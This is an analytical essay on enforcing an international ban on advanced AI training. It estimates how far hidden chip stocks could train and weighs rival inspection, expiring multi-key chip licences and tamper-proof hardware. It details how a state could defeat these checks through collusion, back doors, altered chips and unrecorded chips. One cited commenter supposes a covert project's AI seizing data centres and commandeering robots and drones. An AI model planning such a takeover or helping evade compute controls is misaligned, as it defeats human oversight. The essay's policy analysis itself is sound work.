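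Whistleblowers might come forward for money or protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a government broke the ban and refused to pay a fine, someone else would have to fund the reward. Even with a reward and the asylum that MIRI's agreement offers, staff at a classified site may face prison for talking, and may believe that their work is lawful defence research.

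Whistleblowers also need somewhere safe to report a secret project. Under MIRI's November agreement, the technical body passes everything on to the US and Chinese governments, so an American's report of a secret US project would reach the US government. This is surely unintended, and a clause protecting whistleblowers' identities would help, but the accused government would still learn that someone had reported it.

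Leaders can encourage their officials to speak up. In 1973 James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, ordered employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. They produced a file of nearly 700 pages, and the press reported some of the abuses the following year. Schlesinger was new to the job and wanted to know what his predecessors had done. A leader who had approved a covert AI project would have less reason to ask.

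Spies can look for hidden training without the suspected state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI ban authority would probably depend on them too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to catch each other. Each has good reason to look. But an agency that reports foreign violations to the authority is unlikely to report one by its own government, and the strongest states are also the best at catching foreign spies.

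### Does automated research leave fewer people to talk?

If AI systems do more of the research, there could be far fewer potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, while Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many builders, technicians and suppliers who might also notice a hidden training project.

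If each member of staff independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing a project in a given year, the formula used for council deadlock gives a 92 per cent chance of a leak within a year for a project with 500 staff, and 22 per cent for one with 50. The 0.5 per cent is invented and could be far too high for a disciplined state programme. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet about 15 years passed before a senior insider exposed it. A leak is also useful only if somebody believes it and acts in time.

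Automation of AI research is advancing quickly. A MIRI researcher who discussed covert projects after MIRI published its November 2025 agreement thought AI systems weren't yet good enough to drive AI research. By June 2026, Scher reported that leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, though people remained important. He expects AI to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He writes that "only compute is needed" once AI is good enough at this work.

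Some people would still have to know about the hidden training. Baker and colleagues expect such a project to still need human leaders and staff to build and maintain data centres. This is a weaker safeguard at an existing classified site, where the technicians already have security clearances and may not know what the machines are computing. The experts whom foreign agencies would be watching might not need to be there.

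AI systems could also help the inspectors by reviewing far more code and records than people can and reporting only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse illegal tasks and report them. A state that controlled the model could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the violation.

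Scher suggests stopping companies from developing AI that can do AI research, or at least from letting it spread, so that human experts are still needed. If such systems already exist when a ban begins, the countries whose companies built them will have the easiest access. An enforcer could then have both the chips and the automated researchers, while an ordinary member would have to steal or build them.

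### When one government can weaken several checks

Inspectors don't need any single method to be perfect. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others. Suppose factory records, B's intelligence services and whistleblowers each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a project at an undeclared site. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

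1 − 0.6³ = 78 per cent

This is a good reason to use several methods, even mediocre ones. But an enforcer that controls the chip supply could make one of them useless. If A can falsify the factory records, the chance of detection falls to 64 per cent. If A and B also agree to ignore each other's projects, B's intelligence services no longer help, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. Other countries would then have to rely on someone inside A's project being willing to talk.

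## How far could a hidden project get?

A hidden project with 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's proposed training limit in about three days, but it would need about four years to match the largest training runs of mid-2025. A project with 500,000 chips could match them in a month. Either project would probably also need better methods to get far beyond existing models. Estimates of how fast a secret team could improve its methods differ enormously.

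### How many chips would escape a count

The MIRI researcher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay outside monitoring. The guess isn't based on a calculation, and the researcher says nobody knows the true number. A state might set chips aside before the agreement. It might also buy gaming chips in bulk and modify them, though other governments would be more likely to notice that. The number of unmonitored chips should fall over time as some break and inspectors find others.

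AI Futures Project's modelling starts from the share of chips that inspectors could find, which Astral Codex Ten gives as 98.5 per cent. Most AI chips are in enormous data centres, and inspectors could trace many of the others through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox similarly estimate that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

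The scenario itself has a slightly different figure. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the plan, reports that the United States and China each become confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800. About 1 per cent of sales can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images lead inspectors to half of these chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty for handing in the rest.

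These percentages are judgements about how a competent government would perform, and nobody has tried such a count. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 per cent would be 3 million, six times the MIRI researcher's highest guess.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the effort well. At the time of the plan's release, the median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000.

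Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so investigators can find evidence of many smuggled chips. Smuggled chips also aren't necessarily hidden, since many may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where a joint count would find them if the Chinese government cooperated. Still, the estimate shows that sellers' records can miss hundreds of thousands of chips in one country, so 500,000 looks low as an upper limit.

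The supplement's estimate is also for a Chinese effort under competent American scrutiny. An American project could be larger, because the United States has more chips to leave out of its declaration and its officials would help run the count.

### What those chips could train

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to complete four training runs, assuming the chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed. At that rate, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. *AI 2027*, AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, gives the figure for GPT-4 and also describes a fictional company preparing for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, and the largest runs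 of 2026 may well be bigger.

| Training run | 16 chips | 10,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit, 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 3 days | 84 minutes |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | 100 years | 2 months | 28 hours |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 years | 4 years | 1 month |
| The fictional run, 10²⁸ | 50,000 years | 80 years | 19 months |

In a year, 10,000 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and 500,000 could perform about 6 × 10²⁷. The larger project would have to use all its chips for one training run to match the times in the table, which would be difficult if it had scattered them among many sites. It would also need some chips for experiments and for running the finished model.

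MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, so secretly training another GPT-4 would break the ban without giving anyone a monopoly, because everyone else would already have something better. Getting ahead through computing power alone would require running A's 10,000 chips for years.

By starting from an existing model, A could avoid four years of catching up. An enforcer could already have copies of the strongest models, from its own companies or from the authority's testing programme. A's site would reach MIRI's lower limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about seven hours. It is hard to predict how much A could improve an existing model this way.

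### Experiments, people and data

New methods often take little computing power to develop. According to research cited by the MIRI researcher, about two-thirds of recent innovations came from developers using less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds took less than 10²² FLOP of experiments. Limits on chips alone would therefore have stopped only about a third of them.

This helps a small covert project. In a year, 10,000 chips could complete about 12,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP each. But the research may understate the compute needed for a discovery, because researchers also test methods that fail. A method that works on a small model may also fail on a large one, so a project has to test its best ideas on large models.

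MIRI proposes to make those larger tests harder with a list of approved techniques. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips would have to submit the code, and inspectors, probably with automated tools, would check it for methods not on the list. A covert team could invent a new method on a few unmonitored chips but couldn't test it at scale in a declared data centre without risking detection. A project with 10,000 hidden chips wouldn't need a declared data centre, because it could finish a 10²² FLOP run on its own chips in about 42 minutes.

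The project would also need data and capable researchers, who are few and fairly easy to watch. One way to get data is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This works well until a team is ahead of everyone, when it has no stronger model to copy and has to find or generate its own data.

### How fast would its methods improve?

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in computing needs, and GPT-2's cost fell by an average of 2.5-fold a year over about seven years. Both rates come from an open field where thousands of researchers read one another's papers and have vast numbers of chips, so they may be a poor guide to the progress of a small team working alone.

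Estimates of how fast a covert team would progress vary widely. The MIRI researcher guessed that losing the best 500 people would cut progress to a third of its current rate. According to Hamamoto, progress is at least ten times slower than before in Plan S, AI Futures Project's account of a complete halt. The reply to the project's announcement that imagined a covert team after a shutdown supposed that the team's methods would become ten or a hundred times as efficient in about a decade.

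The next table compares these rates over ten years, and its last column allows for broken chips. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement thinks most chips fail after about five years of use, while the MIRI researcher knows of no good estimate. If failures are random and the average chip lasts five years, about 14 per cent still work after ten years.

| Assumption | Gain in efficiency after 10 years | Gain in useful computing power after chip failures |
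|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's rate | 3 times | A loss of about 60 per cent |
| The reply's lower figure | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| A third of today's rate | 39 times | 5 times |
| The reply's higher figure | 100 times | 14 times |
| Today's full rate of threefold a year | 59,000 times | 8,000 times |

At the slowest rate, the project would be weaker after ten years than when it started. At today's full rate, 10,000 chips would do the work of 80 million. That seems unlikely for a team cut off from the rest of the field, but even at a third of today's rate, a project could improve a great deal given enough time. A project that could steal replacement chips, or ran its chips only part of the time, would do better than the last column shows.

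Part of the disagreement is whether better methods help small projects at all. A commenter on the announcement claims that about 90 per cent of past progress in methods depended on scale, meaning the improvements helped mainly in large training runs. If so, a project with few chips would miss most of the benefit. Another commenter thinks researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Nothing in the record rules this out, and a hidden project that found such a method would hardly need more chips.

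### The case that a covert project would be slow

AI Futures Project expects a covert project to be slow mainly because it would have so few chips. The scenario's 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be 0.25 per cent of the world's 200 million, about half of which would be doing AI research and development. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review of responses to the scenario, someone speaking for AI Futures Project's side says that a covert team would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The team would also struggle to use the expert-level AIs that everyone else could use lawfully, because monitors would notice if the AIs were doing forbidden research.

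The effect of having 30 times less computing power depends on how research speed scales with computing power. In the project's scenario of an unrestrained race, the leading companies take about a year to get from AI that automates coding to superintelligence. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a covert project would need about 30 years. If speed rose only with the square root of computing power, because ideas and good judgement also matter, it would need about five and a half. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the project's own calculation, the chips that inspectors missed would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

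The same commenter estimates a roughly 10 per cent chance that such a project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and a roughly 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. On these estimates, a government should worry more about the deal breaking down or weakening than about a hidden project.

The low figure depends heavily on Plan A's design. Better methods tend to leak to covert projects, but chips don't, so the plan slows research on methods and lets lawful developers build far more computing capacity. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would be less than one chip in 100,000. Under a ban like MIRI's, by contrast, the covert project would compete with models that no longer improved.

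A reader objected that the model might not account for a covert team that copied the design of the human brain. By one rough estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the rated speed of an H100. If somebody learned to use chips as efficiently as the brain uses neurons, 500,000 H100s could be equivalent to 500,000 human minds. The reply was that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success, and that such sudden advances are rare. Although the project would need to succeed only once, that is a fair reason to think success unlikely.

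The team behind the plan doesn't claim much precision. Many members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and the plan lists the subject among those that most need further research.

The 10 per cent figure is probably too low for an enforcer. Its agencies would help run the monitoring that stops others from using lawful AIs for forbidden research. The enforcer would also probably start with more chips, and its inspectors might bring home useful ideas from other countries' laboratories.

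### Breaking out in the open

An enforcer could also break out openly. A would expel B's inspectors, remove their equipment and start training on its declared chips. It would lose secrecy but gain far more computing power. If A had 2 million declared H100s, they could complete the fictional 10²⁸ FLOP run in just under five months, compared with 19 months for 500,000 hidden chips. They would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 hours, possibly before other governments had agreed how to respond.

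A determined government could then add more chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that an American national project could bring the growth in training computing forward by two years. Their estimate is for a country without a ban. A country that had stopped making chips under a ban would have to restart its factories first.

Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, calls the computing capacity that lawful developers would build under the plan "dry tinder". The rules would bar its use for the research that leads most directly to superintelligence, but governments could redirect it quickly if the rules broke down. The danger would grow as the plan succeeded. A five-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need only one in 30,000 of the chips that exist in the scenario in 2034.

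AI Futures Project proposes making the chips easy to destroy. As Hamamoto describes it, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. American centres in Mongolia would face the same threat from China. A government that broke the deal would therefore lose much of the hardware it hoped to use.

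Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that vulnerable data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that feared losing its chips would be under pressure to use them at once or attack first, and a false alarm could trigger either response. Nuclear deterrence relies on submarines and other forces that can survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be easy to destroy. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. His point about pressure seems right, although a mistaken attack on an empty data centre would be much less terrible than a mistaken nuclear launch.

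Another remedy is to allow less computing capacity. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement would heavily restrict the supply of chips while accepting that methods would keep improving, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would be available for an open breakout, but each hidden chip would count for more, and better methods would leak to whoever had hidden it. A large lawful stock of chips helps protect a ban against covert projects but makes the risk of open breakout worse, so it's difficult to protect against both at the same time.

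The two strategies also work well together. A could spend years improving its methods at a secret site with few chips, then take over its declared data centres once it had something worth scaling up. B would see the breakout on the day it happened but might not know that A had already done most of the research. Another commenter on the announcement worries that a covert project's AI could plan the seizure of a few per cent of Plan A's enormous data centres and then take control of the robots and drones that the booming economy has built.

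### How big a lead amounts to a monopoly?

A lead of a few months is not much of a monopoly if rivals can catch up. Suppose A secretly completes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. B takes two months to find out, another month to leave the agreement, and five more to train a similar model on 2 million chips of its own, so A is ahead for eight months. If A's training methods were ten times as efficient as B's, and B couldn't steal or rediscover them, B's training would take about four years. Secret methods could therefore give A a much longer lead than secret chips.

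Whether eight months is enough depends on what the model can do. AI companies already lead one another by months, and none of them has been able to dictate to a government. But in AI Futures Project's race scenario, eight months would cover most of the time between automated coding and superintelligence. Over that period, AI research speeds up from 5 times today's pace to thousands of times. A team that got there first could widen its lead faster than anyone could close it, if it had enough chips to keep going.

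A state might not need superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security discusses which capabilities would upset deterrence past some threshold, which resources determine who can keep up, and how quickly an advantage would spread. One of its examples is AI that speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A country that learned to track its rivals' missile submarines could threaten their ability to retaliate, even if its AI were otherwise ordinary.

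Most other kinds of power would take longer to build and be easier to see. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement argues that a covert project would usually have to use its AI to build robots, factories and drones, which other countries would notice and bomb. The exception would be an AI so capable that it could make overwhelming weapons in a basement. Cyberattacks are a more immediate exception, since they need no factories. Bombing would also be a poor response if the enforcer had nuclear weapons.

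How far a hidden project could get also depends on the state of everyone else's chip industry. The same reader wants governments to dismantle the chip supply chain and expects that rebuilding it and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. That delay would slow a country trying to break out, but it would also slow anyone trying to catch up with a covert project that had kept its chips. In the example with A and B, B would not have the 2 million chips to train on, and A's eight-month lead could last more than a decade unless B found another way to stop A.

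## Can rival inspectors and shared control of chips bind the enforcers?

Rival inspectors could probably stop an enforcer from breaking an AI ban at sites that both sides know about and can enter. Chips that run only with several countries' permission could do more, and might still work if the two strongest governments made a private deal. In late 2025, though, that technology was still years away. Neither method works on chips that nobody has recorded.

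### How two rivals would check each other

Under MIRI's November 2025 agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's data centres. As Scher and colleagues describe it, the checks begin well before anyone trains a model:

1. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country gives the technical body a register of its chip clusters, with the location, type and number of chips and their serial numbers where possible. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
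2. A country that wants to move chips gives 14 days' notice and waits for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, so nobody can write off good chips as scrap and take them elsewhere.
3. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP submits its code and training data. The technical body's staff can read the data under supervision, and a log records who has seen what.
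4. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved methods. Both sides must give written approval before the run starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. They can't take data or storage devices out of the building.
5. During the run, the developer may make only small changes that the technical body approved in advance, and must report each one.

The 1987 missile treaty required much less access. At some factories, inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, without entering the factory. An inspector at the gate of a data centre would learn very little, because someone could send a trained model out over a cable or carry it out in a pocket.

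These steps cover only declared training. To catch forbidden research, the two governments could keep permanent auditors in high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned work. Domestic regulators already do something similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present. An auditor who comes in every day may notice things that a visitor on a two-day tour would probably miss, such as a newly locked room or a team that has stopped discussing its work.

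Each country also runs its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and the technical body's unfiltered reports.

### Why a rival may inspect better than a neutral body

An international inspectorate depends on the governments that fund it. The United States had José Bustani removed as head of the chemical weapons inspectorate in about three months. But A has no say over who runs the inspection service of its rival B. B's inspectors also have a stronger reason to look hard than neutral inspectors do, because B has the most to lose if A secretly builds a better model. They can also use B's satellites and spies, which a neutral body would have to borrow.

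Argentina and Brazil were once nuclear rivals. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear plants. This is encouraging, but the method has had an easy test because neither country had a bomb to hide and the IAEA inspects the same plants.

Rival inspectors could also steal secrets. An inspector who reads a competitor's entire training code will remember some of it, regardless of what the log records. American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi army, and AI inspectors would have far more valuable things to steal. The governments most worried about this would probably ask for a neutral inspectorate, which brings back the problem of who controls it.

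B could also misuse its right of refusal. The agreement doesn't require an inspector to give a reason for withholding approval, so B could hold up a medical model to hurt one of A's companies. A could respond by blocking one of B's models. The threat of retaliation should keep both sides reasonable while relations are good. In a crisis, actual retaliation could halt most monitored training in both countries, although that is a fairly safe way for a ban on advanced AI to fail.

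### Where mutual inspection fails

A's classified site is the hardest case. The agreement allows lighter checks at places that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues offer this concession to make the agreement easier to accept, because they expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres. They still want enough checks to rule out dangerous AI work.

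Capping the size of lightly inspected sites wouldn't help much, because the cap would have to be so low that few defence ministries would accept a supercomputer that fits under it. About 80 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would reach the 10²⁴ limit in a year.

The agreement has a tougher rule that chips must be switched off when nobody can tell what they are doing. But the technical body decides when the rule applies, and either country can veto its decisions. A could therefore keep its site running over B's objections, just as it could refuse a challenge inspection.

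Collusion is a more complete failure. If A and B each have a secret project and each suspects the other, both may prefer keeping quiet to causing a scandal. Without any formal agreement, B's inspectors would stop asking about one of A's sites, and A's inspectors would do the same for B.

Other members have no inspectors of their own in the approval process, though each sends a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict. The two leading governments may also invite countries of their choice to their discussions and show them sensitive information, but they might stop inviting a government that asks awkward questions.

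A third inspector on each team would make collusion riskier. The technical body could draw the inspector's country by lot shortly before each visit, so that A and B wouldn't know in advance whom to bribe or threaten. One drawback is that A's companies would have to show their code to more foreigners. It would be easier to give one or two other governments the same unfiltered reports that the United States and China receive.

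### Chips that need several countries' permission

Engineers might be able to build some of this control into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes giving an AI chip a guarantee processor, which checks how people are using the chip, and a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Scher and Thiergart, the enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected an attempt to break in.

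The guarantee processor could require a licence that expires unless several governments renew it. Each government would sign the licence with its own secret digital key. The processor would check the signatures and its internal clock, and shut the chip down when the licence ran out.

An expiring licence restrains an enforcer much better than an off switch does. MIRI's agreement mentions chips that its council could disable remotely if it couldn't verify compliance. But the council acts by consensus, so A could veto an order to disable its own chips. If the chips instead needed current licences from both A and B to run, B could stop them by not renewing its licence.

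The licence would have to be short. If B stopped signing when A's licence had three months left, A's 10,000 H100s could still perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than it took to train GPT-4. A one-day licence would limit them to about 3.5 × 10²³, safely below the ban's limit for a new model. But if the chips needed new signatures every day, a cyberattack or a broken connection could shut down lawful services across a continent.

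A valid licence also doesn't control what the chips compute. For that, the guarantee processor would need rules, such as a block on training above a certain size. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, suggest that a small group of major states or blocs should approve these rules. All of them would have to sign each new version, which might last three months. If they couldn't agree on the next version, a majority could extend the old one.

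Rules are harder to write than licences, because a chip can count operations but can't detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to fix them or to exploit them. But an AI ban that limits training compute mostly needs chips to count operations.

### How many signatures?

Suppose *n* parties hold keys and a chip needs *k* signatures to run. Any *k* parties can then authorize a forbidden training run. Shutting the chip down takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because that leaves only *k* − 1 parties to sign.

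The table compares three arrangements. Its last two columns assume that each party independently has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a forbidden run and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to renew a lawful licence.

| Signatures needed | Parties that can authorize a forbidden run | Parties that can shut chips down | Chance that a forbidden run gets approval | Chance that a lawful licence lapses |
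|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 8 of 15 | 8 | 8 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

If A and B hold the only two keys, neither can unlock its chips without the other, but together they can use them however they like. If four of five keyholders had to approve, A and B would need two accomplices, and no single government could switch off everyone's chips in a trade dispute. The four-of-five rule would greatly reduce the problem of collusion between inspectors.

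An 8 of 15 arrangement looks safest in the table but is also the hardest to use in an emergency. Seven alarmed governments couldn't stop a training run that the other eight had approved. The percentages also hold only if the parties decide independently. If A led an alliance with eight of the 15 keys, A could authorize its own training whenever it wanted.

Great powers may not accept either of the larger groups. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules, because without one, the others could slow down the type of chip that one country mainly uses. They say a state would need *n* − *k* votes for a veto, but it would need one more than that. Under 4 of 5, a single refusal still leaves the four signatures required. They also suggest giving smaller countries one key to share, which would be modestly better than giving them none.

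Different decisions could need different numbers of signatures. An AI ban might require all five parties to sign to raise the training limit, but only three to keep chips running existing models. One government could then block a loosening of the ban without being able to turn off hospital software. Aarne and Petrie would also like chips to fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when the rules expire, so that people could always run models already confirmed as safe. They think this would be very hard to build into early versions.

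The parties could misuse their signatures too. Suppose all five approve stricter rules because a new training method looks dangerous. Three of them then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in their own data centres. Their chips couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which rules they were using, but a government could claim that the ones not reporting had been lost in transit. It might be better to lock each signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting sets of rules. Researchers still have to work out how to build one.

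### How far the hardware has come

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, so a serious effort that started immediately would have finished around late 2026. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on securing chips in this way. They expected good mechanisms to take another two to five years to develop, though weaker ones could be developed in months. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might then take another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

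These estimates assume a state that would try to defeat the device in secret and would suffer badly if caught. A government that openly left the ban could use saws and acid on thousands of chips until something worked. The enclosure needs to survive that too, or at least destroy enough chips to make the attempt pointless.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the controls into new chips, adding them to old ones, or changing only the chips' firmware or software. One option would reuse the network card that connects a server to others. The easier options are probably weaker, since the chip's owner has physical control of the machine and plenty of time to tamper with it. According to the 2025 overview, early versions may have to compromise on both security and the complexity of the rules.

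Using commercial security parts would save time, but parts that can protect a bank's data from a careless technician may not be secure enough to protect a treaty from the country that hosts the data centre. Aarne and Petrie point out that chip companies rush to release products and that buyers usually can't judge how secure a chip is. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips that anyone can examine, are a better start, though they typically have little money.

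Until the hardware is ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with continuous access to the chips, or else have the chips switched off. MIRI's agreement could therefore begin without the hardware, but until it is in place, an enforcer that expelled its inspectors would still have working chips.

### Back doors and unrecorded chips

A state that makes the chips could weaken the controls before anyone installs them. It might hide a back door in the design, alter some chips in the factory, or produce extra chips with no guarantee processor, and each of these requires a different defence.

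A back door in the design would be in both the plans and every chip, so comparing a finished chip with the plans wouldn't reveal it. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot, because enclosure design is a less mature field than encryption. Aarne and Petrie would have rival states design the enclosure together, justify every choice to one another, and change any choice they couldn't explain, such as the route of a wire.

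If A and B trusted each other too little to work together, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every chip would contain both, and would shut down if their results didn't match. A back door in A's processor wouldn't let A escape the restrictions on its own chips, because B's processor would give a different result. A could still use it to cause false mismatches and switch off B's chips, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't give A a forbidden model. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Other countries could trust the result as long as they didn't expect A and B to collude.

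Aarne and Petrie propose joint supervision to protect the factory. Each major bloc would keep someone on site, and an international official might have to give permission before production machines could make a different design. Another organization would test the chips. Inspectors would assign batches to testing centres and customers at random, so that someone who had altered a few hundred chips couldn't predict where they would end up.

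Inspectors would also take apart about one finished device in every thousand. If A had altered *m* devices, the chance of picking at least one would be:

1 − 0.999ᵐ

The chance of finding at least one altered device is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them and more than 99.99 per cent if there are 10,000. Random teardown should therefore catch a government that needs a whole cluster of altered chips, assuming that inspectors can recognize the alteration. It works poorly against small numbers, since the chance falls below 10 per cent for 100 altered devices and to 0.1 per cent for a single one. One altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model from a protected data centre, and A could then run the model on any suitable chips it had hidden.

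Chips left out of the official count are a more basic problem, because they can't turn up in the sample and wouldn't need a licence. Aarne and Petrie want a register of factories and chipmaking machines, with random visits to check that production lines aren't making unrecorded chips. They admit that no technical mechanism can stop a country with its own complete chip industry from going back to unrestricted chips. One solution would be to divide production so that no country could make AI chips alone. This is already roughly true of the most advanced chips, but the United States and China are spending heavily to change it.

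Licences can at least make missing chips less useful. If a government reported 10,000 licensed chips lost at sea but installed them in a bunker, the other parties could refuse to renew the chips' licences. The chips would then be unusable once their licences expired, unless their enclosures failed.

### What happens when one party breaks the lock

Shared control could also make successful cheating more rewarding. Suppose A finds a way to free its chips while B's are still locked. If the ban relied only on inspection, B could start training its own models the day it found out. With locked chips, B would first have to get the rules changed or break its own locks. If changing the rules required A's signature, A could refuse and keep its lead. A could even switch off B's lawful AI by refusing to renew the licences.

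Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate how much this matters. Two powers can keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or one can cheat and start a race. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing is worth nothing, as is a catastrophe that ruins both. If the chance of catastrophe is *c* and the first to cheat wins with probability *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

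If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 per cent, cheating makes sense only when a state's chance of winning, *p*, is above 74 per cent. They think fast detection would usually keep *p* below that. But locks that restrict only the victim raise *p*. And if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, which a state could reach with a modest head start.

For this reason, they expect an agreement that only verifies what chips do to be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. Their argument is strongest for two parties. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four could release their own chips as soon as they caught A cheating, and A couldn't stop them. The four might disagree about whether to do it, since the ban exists to prevent that kind of race, but A could no longer count on its rivals' chips staying locked.

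### Spreading data centres across several countries

The location of the chips also affects what an enforcer can seize. An AI ban authority could scatter data centres among several countries, as American nuclear planners proposed for uranium plants in 1946.

Spreading chips across countries protects the balance of power between them much better than it protects the ban. Suppose five countries each host 400,000 of the world's 2 million monitored H100s, and one of them, country A, seizes the chips on its soil. A would need about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The other four could finish the same run in six months if they pooled their chips, so A would have no monopoly on large new models. But A could exceed the ban's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two hours.

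Dispersal also does little to stop A from using models that already exist, because A would need only one copy. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could keep a model's weights inside a group of approved machines, even when someone else controls the building. Combining this with dispersal is promising, but it brings back the problem of the single altered chip.

The main objection is political, because the United States has the most chips and would have to send a large share of them abroad and trust the hosts not to keep them. Plan A's exchange, with Chinese centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, is meant to make both sides equally vulnerable, but Friedman's worry about crises applies to any version of it. A chip that checks its location would stop working if a thief moved it to another country, but a host government could seize the chips without moving them, by replacing the guards.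 In that case, only expiring licences would help the owner.

More sites are also harder to watch. MIRI's agreement instead lets the technical body order a country to gather its chips at fewer sites, where inspectors can monitor them and an attacker can disable them quickly. A few very large centres in different countries would be a reasonable compromise.

### An off switch for a minority of members

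The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines many of these ideas. It would create an international organization that controls most of the world's advanced chips, keeps them in one or a few monitored places and develops safe AI there. Member states would have remote off switches that a minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could use together. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the data centres, which would be far from cities for that reason.

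In a group of 15, the low threshold of 30 per cent means five members. This is equivalent to chips that need 11 of 15 signatures, because five refusals would leave only ten. A and B couldn't protect a shared project by persuading a bare majority to ignore it. If each member again has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, lawful work would stop about 1.3 per cent of the time, far less often than under 2 of 2.

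Members of a joint organization can also see much of what it does from the inside. Harack and colleagues think that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, unlike rules for computing in national data centres.

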